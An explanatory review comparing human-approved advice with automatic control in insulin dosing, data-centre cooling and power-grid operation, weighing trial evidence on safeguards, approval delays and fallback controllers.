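Doctors, patients and automatic pumps all set insulin doses, so insulin allows a comparison of advice with closed-loop control. Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, and many people with type 2 diabetes need injections when other drugs no longer work well enough. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can leave a person confused or unconscious the same day. Many trials measure time in range, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

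### The pen sets the steps

People who inject insulin typically take a long-acting dose once a day and a rapid-acting dose with each meal. They set the dose on a pen whose dial moves in fixed steps. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 of the 84 participants used a pen with one-unit steps for their long-acting insulin, five used one with half-unit steps and four used one with two-unit steps. A system that advises these people has to recommend a dose from a finite list, however it calculates that dose.

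Rounding matters more for small doses. Someone who needs 20.4 units and takes 20 is 2% short, but someone who needs 2.5 units for a meal and has a pen that delivers only whole units will be off by half a unit, or 20%. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the error is 25 mg/dL, which is tolerable when the target range is 110 mg/dL wide. For a small child whose glucose falls by 150 mg/dL per unit, the same half unit causes an error of 75 mg/dL.

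In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) argue that insulin suits a deep Q-network because doses are discrete, and their system chooses among doses such as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units. This argument applies better to insulin pens than to their data, which came from 12 people who all used pumps. They report an average glucose of 80 mg/dL, with 64% of the time in range. If both figures describe the same readings, the average could be that low only if glucose was below 70 mg/dL at least 16% of the time, and the recommended limit is 4%.

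A pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin, in much smaller amounts than a pen does. A person who needs 24 units of background insulin a day gets about 0.08 units every five minutes, a sixth of the smallest step on a half-unit pen.

### How often a person would have to decide

Closed-loop pumps adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes, according to Kobayati and colleagues. At five-minute intervals, that is 288 decisions a day. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, approvals would take 48 minutes a day, and many would come at night.

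Delay is a bigger problem than effort. If glucose changes at rate *v* and approval takes time τ, glucose has moved by vτ before the action starts. For example, if glucose is at 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 70 in 20 minutes. A pump can cut the insulin at its next step, but a recommendation that waits half an hour for approval comes too late.

People can respond within minutes if they are watching closely. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, another version of their simulated insulin trial, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) also examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, who, unlike most people with diabetes, had nurses at hand. When staff adjusted the infusion in response to a reading, they typically raised it within 14 minutes of a high one and lowered or stopped it 8 minutes after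 a low one.

The simulation also suggests that designers can't turn a pump's controller into an adviser just by adding an approval button. Frost and colleagues think the learners trained on ten-minute decisions did worse because they chose rates that were safe only if corrected soon. This may not fully explain the result, because the same learners also did worse than expected when they could adjust every ten minutes.

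### Advice that doctors approve

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline RL and found only three with a prospective trial in people, one of them on insulin.

Four systems illustrate insulin advice in practice, although only two clearly use RL. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built RL-DITR for hospital patients (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*). Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested iNCDSS on similar patients (*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*). GLUCOSE, from Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), covers the first day after heart surgery (*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*). The McGill system, from Kobayati and colleagues, is an app that adults with type 1 diabetes use at home.

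| System | RL? | Doses | Who approves | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | Yes | 1 to 40 units, planned over seven periods a day | A doctor, twice a day | 90.2% |
| iNCDSS | Not described as RL | Injected doses for the next 24 hours | A doctor, each morning | 98.9% |
| GLUCOSE | Yes, offline | Continuous hourly doses, rounded to whole units | Nobody yet, as it has only run on old records | – |
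| McGill system | No | Weekly changes to dose settings, with doses in pen steps | The patient, plus a clinician for large changes | 91.9% |

RL-DITR learned from the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes. Its patient model predicts how glucose will respond to insulin. Its policy is trained using this model, with a penalty for doses that differ from what doctors gave. The patient model is only a rough substitute for a patient, since its predictions were off by 38 mg/dL on average, about a third of the width of the target range. Imitating doctors should limit the harm from these errors, as should the frequent glucose readings, which show how the patient actually responded.

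Wang and colleagues tried the system on 16 patients for up to five days each. Average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL between the first and last day, but there was no control group, and the patients were in hospital to get their glucose down. Before the trial, the researchers had estimated that doctors' own adjustments would lower it by about 45 mg/dL, the same drop they then observed with the system.

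An earlier stage of their study shows why adoption rates are hard to interpret. Endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the system's plans, then repeated the review at least two weeks later, after working with the system. They adopted 77.5% of the plans the second time, more than in the first review. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, and if the plans were the same both times, better advice can't explain it.

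The iNCDSS trial is much stronger evidence. Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses from the system or from senior endocrinologists. Over five days, time in range averaged 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval, −2.7 to 8.0). This met the trial's preset standard for non-inferiority, which required ruling out a loss of 6 points or more, but it didn't show that the system was better.

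Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial effectively tested the system's own doses. It is good evidence that those doses were sound for these patients, who did not include people with severe kidney disease, serious infections or planned surgery. The eight refusals may have prevented harm, but the trial had no group in which the system acted without a doctor, so it provides little evidence that requiring approval made the doses safer.

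Doctors in the simulated sepsis ward refused safe advice far more often. Insulin doses are probably easier to agree on because doctors have a clear target and can see the next day whether a dose worked.

### Hourly doses after heart surgery

GLUCOSE uses conservative Q-learning, but learns the whole distribution of possible outcomes for each dose instead of only the average. This should help it account for rare, dangerous lows in blood sugar. It learns with continuous doses rather than bins, and Desman and colleagues round the doses to whole units afterwards to make them easier to interpret and apply. They also cap them at 10 units an hour, which only 2.3% of recorded doses exceeded.

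Insulin dosing is an easier problem for RL than sepsis treatment because a dose's effect on glucose shows up within hours. The researchers could therefore use a discount factor γ of 0.67, which makes the error multiplier 1/(1 − γ) about 3, compared with 100 in many sepsis systems.

However, the reward penalizes some glucose readings within the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL that Desman and colleagues define as appropriate control. The reward is +0.2 between 140 and 180, the recommended target for critically ill patients, and falls steadily to −1 at 70 and at 220, so a reading of 100 scores −0.49. Penalizing doctors who kept glucose near 100 may explain part of the system's advantage in fitted Q-evaluation, where it scored 0.0 and the doctors scored −1.29. The researchers had also picked the best of 200 trained models based on the models' scores on the same test patients. On patients from other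 hospitals, the advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39.

Desman and colleagues also compared the system with clinicians on 20 past patients, ten from the original hospital and ten from other hospitals. Two endocrinologists chose the dose they thought best for each hour. They could see each patient's whole record, including later glucose readings. The researchers used the average of the two doses as the reference.

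| Average difference from the endocrinologists, in units | Original hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Senior intensivists, with hindsight | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensivists, with hindsight | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners, with hindsight | 1.23 | 2.28 |

Without seeing later readings, GLUCOSE was significantly closer to the reference than the treating doctors were, and not significantly different from the other three groups. Rounding changes a dose by at most half a unit, so it can't explain most of the remaining disagreement, at least at the other hospitals.

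Two more senior intensivists then rated the plans without knowing who or what had produced them. They judged GLUCOSE's plans to be about as safe, effective and acceptable as the clinicians' plans, or better. This is encouraging, but the ratings are opinions about 20 patients who never received the recommended doses. Desman and colleagues propose next running the system silently alongside normal care, followed by a clinical trial.

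### Advice that patients approve at home

At home, the patient approves and injects the dose. Once a week, the McGill system fits a model of the patient's glucose to the past week's readings and estimates which settings would have worked best. It uses Bayesian statistics to combine this estimate with what it learned in earlier weeks, then updates the long-acting dose and the settings for meal doses. The patient can override any of these updates.

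A clinician had to approve a change only if it moved a setting more than 30% from its starting value or its last approved value. Clinicians approved all 50 such changes unmodified. The check may still be useful, because the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6% even with no refusals in 50 cases, and one refusal might prevent a serious overdose.

Kobayati and colleagues measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the past few months. Over 12 weeks, it fell by 0.40 percentage points more with the system than with a similar app that did not adapt (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75). Time in range did not differ between the groups, which makes the benefit less certain. But in a randomised trial, a weekly algorithm from the University of Virginia improved time in range compared with patients' own adjustments, according to HospiMedica's *CGM-Based Algorithm Enhances Insulin Dose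 Adjustment in Type 2 Diabetes*. Longer trials with more people are needed to confirm this, according to UVA School of Medicine's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026).

Advice on doses for individual meals has a weaker record. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including two of systems that adjust meal doses according to how similar past meals turned out. Users accepted 78.7% of the doses from the first system, ABC4D, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator. Users of the second, PEPPER, typically accepted 87%. Neither system clearly improved time in range. The refused doses might have improved it, or users may have been right to refuse them.

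Another trial in the review shows that waiting for a clinician can delay useful dose changes. People with type 2 diabetes told a voice assistant their morning glucose, and it adjusted their dose of long-acting insulin by rules that clinicians had approved in advance. Over eight weeks, it made 7.3 adjustments per person, compared with 1.6 under usual care. Of its users, 81% reached their glucose target, compared with 25% of people under usual care. The trial was small and relied on readings that patients reported themselves. The dosing rules came from ordinary guidelines, so they are unlikely to explain the gain. More frequent adjustment and better adherence are more plausible causes.

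### Pumps that adjust themselves

A closed-loop system connects a glucose sensor to a pump through an algorithm. One common algorithm, model predictive control, forecasts glucose under different insulin rates, carries out the first step of the best plan and recalculates when the next reading arrives. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes RL controllers, including one tested on virtual patients. RL is still rare in these systems, so the pump trials are evidence about automatic control rather than RL.

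The evidence for closed-loop insulin delivery is strong. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that closed-loop delivery added 22 percentage points to time in range, or more than five hours a day. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a trial of 102 children aged two to five, in which it added 12.4 points. A child of that age can't approve a dose, so without automation a parent would have to be awake to make any change at night.

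Pumps have safety limits that act without anyone's approval. Some systems stop delivering insulin when they predict low glucose, but they can't remove insulin already in the body, so they have to predict the low early enough for stopping to help. People also have to cope when the automation stops. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 people on dialysis, in which closed-loop delivery raised the time spent in the target glucose range from 37.7% to 52.8%. The one severe episode of low glucose during closed-loop treatment happened while the algorithm was not running.

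Many systems are "hybrid", which means that the user still has to announce meals. Rapid-acting insulin takes 90 to 120 minutes to reach its full effect, so a pump that responds only after glucose rises starts too late. Fully closed-loop systems don't require announcements, but perhaps control glucose somewhat less well. In one pilot that Rodrigues and colleagues review, six adults had a time in range of 67.7% without announcing meals and 70.5% with a simplified form of announcement. Six people are too few to establish a difference, but the example shows that users can do something useful besides approving doses, which is to tell the pump about a meal before their glucose rises.

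Another trial in the same review comes closest to testing approval directly. It compared a system that detected exercise and adjusted the insulin by itself with one that asked the user to confirm the exercise first. During a 12-hour session in a clinic, glucose was low 1.3% of the time with the automatic system and 2.5% with confirmation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the full 76 hours, glucose was in range 71.2% of the time with the automatic system and 75.5% with confirmation. The two systems also calculated their adjustments differently, so the trial can't isolate the effect of asking.

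### What approval adds and costs

These trials don't show whether advice or automatic control works better. Time in range was 76.4% both with iNCDSS and with the closed-loop pump in *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, a trial in surgical patients. But iNCDSS was compared with senior endocrinologists, whose patients reached 73.6%, while the closed-loop pump was compared with conventional pumps, which reached 61.2%. The patients, their illnesses and the length of treatment also differed. A fair test would use the same algorithm in two groups of similar patients, with a person approving its doses in only one group. COYOTE, a planned trial of 244 people described in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, will instead compare automatic delivery with standard insulin treatment.

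Approving weekly changes takes little time, and a clinician may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as a plan to start the patient on steroids, which raise glucose. The main drawback is delay if clinicians are scarce. Reviewing only large changes, as in the McGill system, avoids most of that delay.

Daily approval suits a hospital, where a doctor sees the patient every morning anyway, but finding errors this way can take a lot of time. If each check in the iNCDSS trial took one minute, doctors spent 95 minutes checking for every recommendation they rejected. The checking may be worthwhile if the rejected doses were dangerous, but the trial doesn't report how harmful they would have been.

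Approving a recommended dose at mealtimes takes the patient a few seconds, and the patient knows what they are about to eat and whether they will take a long walk afterwards. Hourly approval is realistic only where staff already check the patient that often, as in intensive care.

Requiring the user to approve a pump's dose every five minutes would defeat the purpose of the pump and add little safety. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a dose of 0.08 units lowers it by about 4 mg/dL, so a single wrong dose hardly matters. The danger is a long run of wrong doses, caused for example by a faulty sensor that reads too high, and someone approving doses one at a time could easily miss the pattern. A limit on total insulin over several hours, or an alarm that prompts a finger-prick test, would be a better safeguard.

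## Data-centre cooling: from recommendations to direct control

None of the insulin trials tested the same algorithm with and without a person approving its doses. Google has come closer to that comparison with its data-centre cooling. In 2016 its operators carried out a machine-learning system's recommendations themselves. By 2018 a newer version was adjusting the cooling equipment directly, largely because the operators had found carrying out the recommendations too much work.

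Servers turn electricity into heat, which pumps, fans, chillers and cooling towers carry outdoors. The settings of these machines interact. For example, running the cooling towers harder takes more power but gives the chillers colder water, so the chillers use less power. The best settings change with the weather and the amount of computing. In conventional plants, the settings follow rules that engineers wrote in advance.

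### Advice that operators carried out

Google started with a simpler tool. The Next Platform quotes Joe Kava, the company's vice-president of data centres, as saying that operators at five sites used it to find the most efficient settings for a given day's weather and computing load.

The later system came from Google and its AI company, DeepMind. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. The system used these predictions to check automatically that its recommendations would stay within operating limits, although a person carried them out.

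Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.17 and save 2.5% of the building's energy. VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) describes the 15% as a cut in PUE itself, which would lower the same site's PUE to 1.02 and eliminate nearly all its overhead.

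Google's published graph covers one day. PUE drops when the recommendations start and jumps back when they stop, which is good evidence that the new settings worked that day but little evidence about the average over a year. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, note that other researchers criticised the 40% figure as hard to reproduce. They contrast it with a better-documented 17.9% cost reduction, also at Google's data centres, from model predictive control, the method that many insulin pumps use. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a model predictive control system that sets fan speeds and water flow using a simple linear model of the server floor, which it learns through limited, safe experiments.

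### Why the operators wanted automation

Gamble and Gao (2018) say in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the idea of direct control came from the operators. The operators had learned some better practices from the recommendations, but carrying out the recommendations took too much "effort and supervision".

One of those practices was to spread the cooling load over more machines. This probably works because the power a fan or pump needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, but use 2 × (1/2)³, or a quarter, of the power. Gao also told Trellis, for *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, that the system had suggested reducing water flow where engineers would normally have increased it. Operators who have learned a practice like this can apply it without the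 system, so advice can have lasting value even if people find it tiresome to follow.

Adjusting the settings continually is harder by hand. The 2018 system makes a new decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, the same as an insulin pump. If each decision could change 12 settings, operators might have to enter up to 3,456 values a day. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, told VentureBeat that automation allowed "more granular actions at greater frequency, while making fewer mistakes". Under Claim 5, the person is a safeguard against the system's errors, but by his account people also added errors. Fuenffinger gave no figures, though, and his remark was part of Google's announcement.

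Google could have kept human approval and removed the manual work by letting operators accept each set of changes with one click. Its public accounts don't mention trying this. Operators would still have had to judge unfamiliar combinations of settings, which can be difficult. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch, the system changed a plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. Closer scrutiny showed the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. An operator who had to approve it on the spot might have refused. This is a single anecdote, and a company is more likely to publicise a surprising decision that turned out well.

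Starting with recommendations also seems to have made automation easier to accept. According to *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Kava said that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving the new one more control.

### Safeguards in place of approval

In the direct-control system, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system drops any combination it has little confidence in and checks the rest against the operators' safety limits. It then sends the best one to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits before applying it.

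After an action, software monitors the plant for violations. If one occurs, the software puts the plant into a neutral state, handing over gradually to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the conventional rules. The designers restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result.

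Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, which they credit to the growing amount of training data. But they compared the results with the plants' performance before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment may have contributed. The original 40% saving is based on a different measure and baseline, so it is impossible to tell how much of it Google gave up for safety.

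Google's experience supports claim 5 in one respect. Advice was simpler to introduce, because operators made every change themselves and the system needed no automatic handover. But it was harder to keep using, because operators had to keep making those changes. Restrictions on settings, which applied at both stages, limited errors even though the 2018 system considered billions of possible actions rather than a short list.

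### Choosing among 100,000 combinations

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest technical account of this approach, based on a later project. The team worked with Trane, which provides building-management systems, to control the chiller plants at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Neither site is a data centre, but the core algorithm is similar to Google's.

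That similarity is relevant to whether Google's system is RL at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source showing that it isn't ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own method RL and say it resembles the data-centre one, which is fairly strong evidence that Google's system is RL too. The boundary between RL and predictive control is blurry in any case. The Q-values in Luo and colleagues' system predict energy use over only the next 15 minutes, and the system chooses again every five minutes, much as a predictive controller does.

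The system, called BCOOLER, has 12 settings at one of the sites. Seven are continuous and five are discrete.

| Setting | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Temperature of each of three chillers | 40–52°F |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Chilled water pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F |
| Chillers running in mechanical cooling | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
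| Chillers running in free cooling | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Chilled water pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |

In free cooling, the plant uses cold outdoor air instead of the chillers' compressors. The continuous settings can only move in fixed steps, because the equipment isn't precise enough for finer changes.

Every five minutes, the system chooses an action as follows:

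1. It draws several values for each continuous setting, most of them close to the current value and a few further away.
2. It combines these with the discrete settings, removing combinations that break a rule as it goes. Four values for each continuous setting would give 4⁷ × 432, or about 7 million combinations, but the rules typically leave around 100,000.
3. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each remaining combination, along with 24 readings that have limits, such as water temperatures. The spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.
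4. It discards any combination that might break a limit. For an upper limit *u*, a combination stays only if

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$$

where μ_c is the average prediction for that reading and σ_c is the standard deviation across the networks.

5. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it instead tries something promising but uncertain, to learn from the result.

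Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. One combination has an average predicted temperature of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F. These add up to 44.9°F, so it passes. Another has a lower average prediction, 44.2°F, but the networks' predictions vary more and the standard deviation is 1.0°F. The total is 45.2°F, so it fails.

Discretisation has a safety benefit here because the system can check every candidate against every rule, whereas the researchers found it difficult to build a network that would output a single action and always respect all the rules. But a person couldn't read a list of 100,000 candidates that changes every five minutes. This is a different form of claim 2, with software vetting the options under the conditions in which the system will use them rather than beforehand.

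### What the building managers required

Trane and the building managers gave the researchers 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The system can guarantee that it stays within the action limits, because it chooses the actions. It has to predict the sensor readings, so some violations of those limits are unavoidable. In one of the live tests, BCOOLER kept within these limits about as often as the conventional controller did.

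Writing the limits was difficult. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to state all their requirements in advance. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action. Others prohibited actions that the conventional controller took routinely, so Trane relaxed them. People still had to use judgement, but about the limits rather than each action.

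BCOOLER could take control only after an operator at the plant flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Trane and the researchers could also turn it off whenever its choices made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

The researchers also tested whether the model's networks predicted a few dozen known relationships. For example, past data showed that running two chillers takes more power than running one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. The combined score on these tests was the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Early versions failed badly because they were trained on the conventional controller's records, in which many settings never changed, so the networks learned to ignore the settings.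 Training only on BCOOLER's own data helped, although there was about a tenth as much of it. Designers of sepsis systems can't do the same because those systems learn only from old records.

BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's before-and-after figures. The two controllers alternated daily for three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, leaving out the first two hours after each change. Trane had already tuned the conventional controller, so the gain over a typical plant might be larger. But savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, and the tests ran mostly in milder conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that these were two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

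### Continuous control in a working data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tested direct control in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Their system sets the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit, so a room with 11 units has 22 continuous settings. It learned from past records without a simulator and ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024.

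The data centre's operator let the researchers control only four cooling units per room at first, then six, then all of them. The units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14% to 18% with four units under RL control, and by 20% to 21% with all of them. Starting with four units therefore gave up only part of the savings while limiting the harm a bad policy could do.

The savings figures need some care because the tests with all the units took place in October and November, while the baseline came from two days in May. They also cover only the air-cooling units. RL tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which can shift some work to the chillers, so the data centre as a whole may have saved less. In one room, the units' energy use fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% of the servers' energy use. Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research and has staff among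 the co-authors, may also have an interest in the result.

Zhan and colleagues handled temperature limits differently from Luo and colleagues. Instead of removing risky actions, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each temperature sensor, proportional to

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{T - \rho}\right)$$

where *T* is the temperature and ρ is the limit. If both are in degrees, this is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it, so the system has a reason to keep some distance. No violations occurred in the commercial data centre. In a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit, conservative Q-learning used little energy but exceeded the temperature limit, while the researchers' own method didn't. A method designed to be cautious about scarce data can still be careless about heat.

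There is little other evidence from working data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists an RL system that TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, launched with the Vector Institute to cool its network sites. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticises researchers for rarely connecting the accuracy of their predictions to the energy actually saved.

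### The cost of coarse settings and slow changes

Under the cube law, coarse settings waste a lot of energy because an operator has to round up to be safe. Jadhav and Liu report that operators of the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee run its water pumps at about 200 kilograms per second in winter and 350 to 400 in summer, and identify this step-like pattern as the main source of wasted energy. Suppose the computer needs 250 and the choices are 200 and 375. The pumps have to run at 375, which takes (375/250)³, or nearly 3.4 times, as much power as running at 250. With settings 10% apart, the excess would be at most 33%.

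In a simulation based on a year of Frontier's records, adjusting flow and water temperature freely would have saved 30.1% of the energy. Limiting how fast the settings could change would still have saved 27.8%. This is encouraging for designers who want to prevent sudden changes, but the calculation used conventional optimisation rather than RL, and nobody had tried the settings on the real plant.

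### Conditions that made direct control acceptable

Cooling water and air take minutes to respond, so a bad setting usually has little time to do harm before the next decision. The delay also gives a person time to approve an action, so it isn't by itself a reason to automate. Approval became impractical because there were so many decisions.

It also mattered that most actions were easy to reverse. A plant can change its water flow and change it back within minutes. But switching chillers on and off too often is bad practice, and the managers allowed no more than one switch every two hours. BCOOLER's learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the researchers wrote separate rules to decide how many chillers to run. They did not let BCOOLER set the order in which chillers start, because the plant could change that only every few weeks. In medicine, an infusion rate is as easy to change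 as a water flow, but changing it back may not undo the harm to a patient.

The designers could also fall back on the conventional controller, which already worked. It was less efficient, but it could run the plant at any moment without a person having to work out what to do. Because meters show energy use almost immediately, the researchers could compare the two controllers by running them on alternate days. Doctors have no such direct measurement of whether a sepsis treatment saved a life.

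Faulty sensors can prevent a fallback from being triggered. At one plant, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor used to enforce a 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F by the main sensor. An operator checking settings one by one might have rejected 47°F as too high. But if the main sensor had been faulty instead, the water could have been too warm and still passed every automatic check.

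Human override has a similar weakness, because operators who no longer approve each action may not notice when they should step in. Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators took back control, or how often the automatic handover happened first.

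## Power stations and electricity grids: suggestions to control-room operators

Google's operators no longer enter recommended settings by hand, but operators in some power stations and grid control rooms still do. Most settings in a coal-fired power station are continuous, such as the position of an air valve. Grid operators also make choices that are discrete by nature, such as whether to open or close a circuit breaker.

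### Exact settings for coal-fired boilers

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows it into a burner with air, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Operators try to burn the coal completely without sending too much heat up the chimney. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that most modern units have a combustion efficiency of 90% to 94%. It estimates that raising efficiency by half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

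DeepThermal recommends settings to control-room operators, and all of its actions are continuous. Its developers began with about 100 control variables and merged those that work in the same way, which left 30 to 50, depending on the plant. Even with two levels each, 30 settings would have over a billion combinations.

The system couldn't learn by trial and error in a working power station, and nobody had an accurate simulator of one. The researchers therefore trained a simulator on one to two years of readings from more than 800 sensors, taken every 20 to 30 seconds. The simulator is a neural network with three linked parts, which model grinding the coal, burning it and producing steam. A change in the grinding affects the predicted fire, which affects the predicted steam.

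A learned simulator makes mistakes, and a policy trained on it can learn to exploit them. DeepThermal's offline RL method, MORE, makes two checks on each simulated step:

1. It adds small random errors to the inputs several times and measures how much the prediction varies. If the prediction varies too much, MORE discards the step.
2. It estimates how common this combination of state and settings is in the records. If the estimate *p* is below a threshold *l*, MORE keeps the step but shrinks its reward *r* to

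$$\frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,(l - p)}$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, a step that falls 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. The policy can therefore depart from the operators' habits, but only for a large predicted gain. MORE trains on the remaining simulated steps together with the real records. It also learns a second Q-value, for the expected cost of breaking limits on things like pressure and temperature, and penalises policies for which this cost is too high.

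In the control room, a screen shows the current value of each setting with the recommended value below it. Red marks a large gap between the two and yellow marks a medium one, so operators can see which of the dozens of settings need attention. The colours discretise the urgency of a change rather than the recommended value. This is a good way to make continuous advice readable (claim 3).

It doesn't reduce the work of following the advice, though. If the recommendations changed as often as the training records, an operator with 30 settings would have to enter at least 60 values a minute. Operators presumably adjust a few settings at a time, so the plant runs on a mixture of the policy and their own habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed that such a mixture can do worse than either alone. Zhan and colleagues don't report how closely the operators followed the advice.

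The researchers installed the system at four plants and give detailed results for six tests at two of them. Operators followed the recommendations for one to two hours, and combustion efficiency rose by 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. Other readings also suggested better combustion. In one test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

These gains compare the best reading during each test with the reading at the start, so normal fluctuation could explain part of them. The tests had no comparison periods in which operators tried equally hard without the advice. They are reasonable evidence that the settings helped for an hour or so, but they provide little evidence about savings over a year. They do show that operators can use continuous advice.

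### Switches with only two positions

Grid operators have to keep the current in every power line within its limit. If a line stays overloaded for too long, protective equipment disconnects it, and its power shifts to other lines. Those lines may then overload too, which can lead to a blackout.

One remedy for an overloaded line is redispatch, which means raising output at some power stations and lowering it at others. These adjustments are continuous and expensive. A cheaper remedy is to change the grid's topology, or how its parts connect, by disconnecting a line or splitting a substation. A substation often has two busbars, which are conductors that lines and generators attach to. When a switch called a coupler joins them, they act as a single junction. Opening the coupler creates two junctions, so power takes different routes and may bypass the overloaded line.

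Listing these actions loses no precision, because a line can't be partly attached to a busbar. The difficulty is the number of combinations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) puts the upper limit at 2^532 for a test grid with 118 substations, so someone still has to decide which few to show an operator.

### From 70,000 actions to a shortlist

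Researchers at the French grid operator RTE and partner organisations have run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants submit programs that control a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition shown at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, which attracted over 300 participants. Each program had to keep the grid running for a simulated week in five-minute steps. An opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines in one track, and the share of renewable energy varied in the other. Programs could choose from more than 70,000 discrete actions and adjust generation in 40 continuous dimensions.

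Each competing program had 30 minutes of computing time for 24 test weeks. A program that kept the grid running through every week would have about 37 milliseconds per step, far too little to simulate every action. The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, trained a neural network to pick the most promising actions and then used an optimisation algorithm to choose among them, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). Eight of the top ten teams in one track and nine in the other used reinforcement learning, but all of them also simulated actions before taking them.

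A particular weakness of RL here is that programs often learn to do nothing, because the usual topology is satisfactory most of the time and better ones are rare (*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, 2025).

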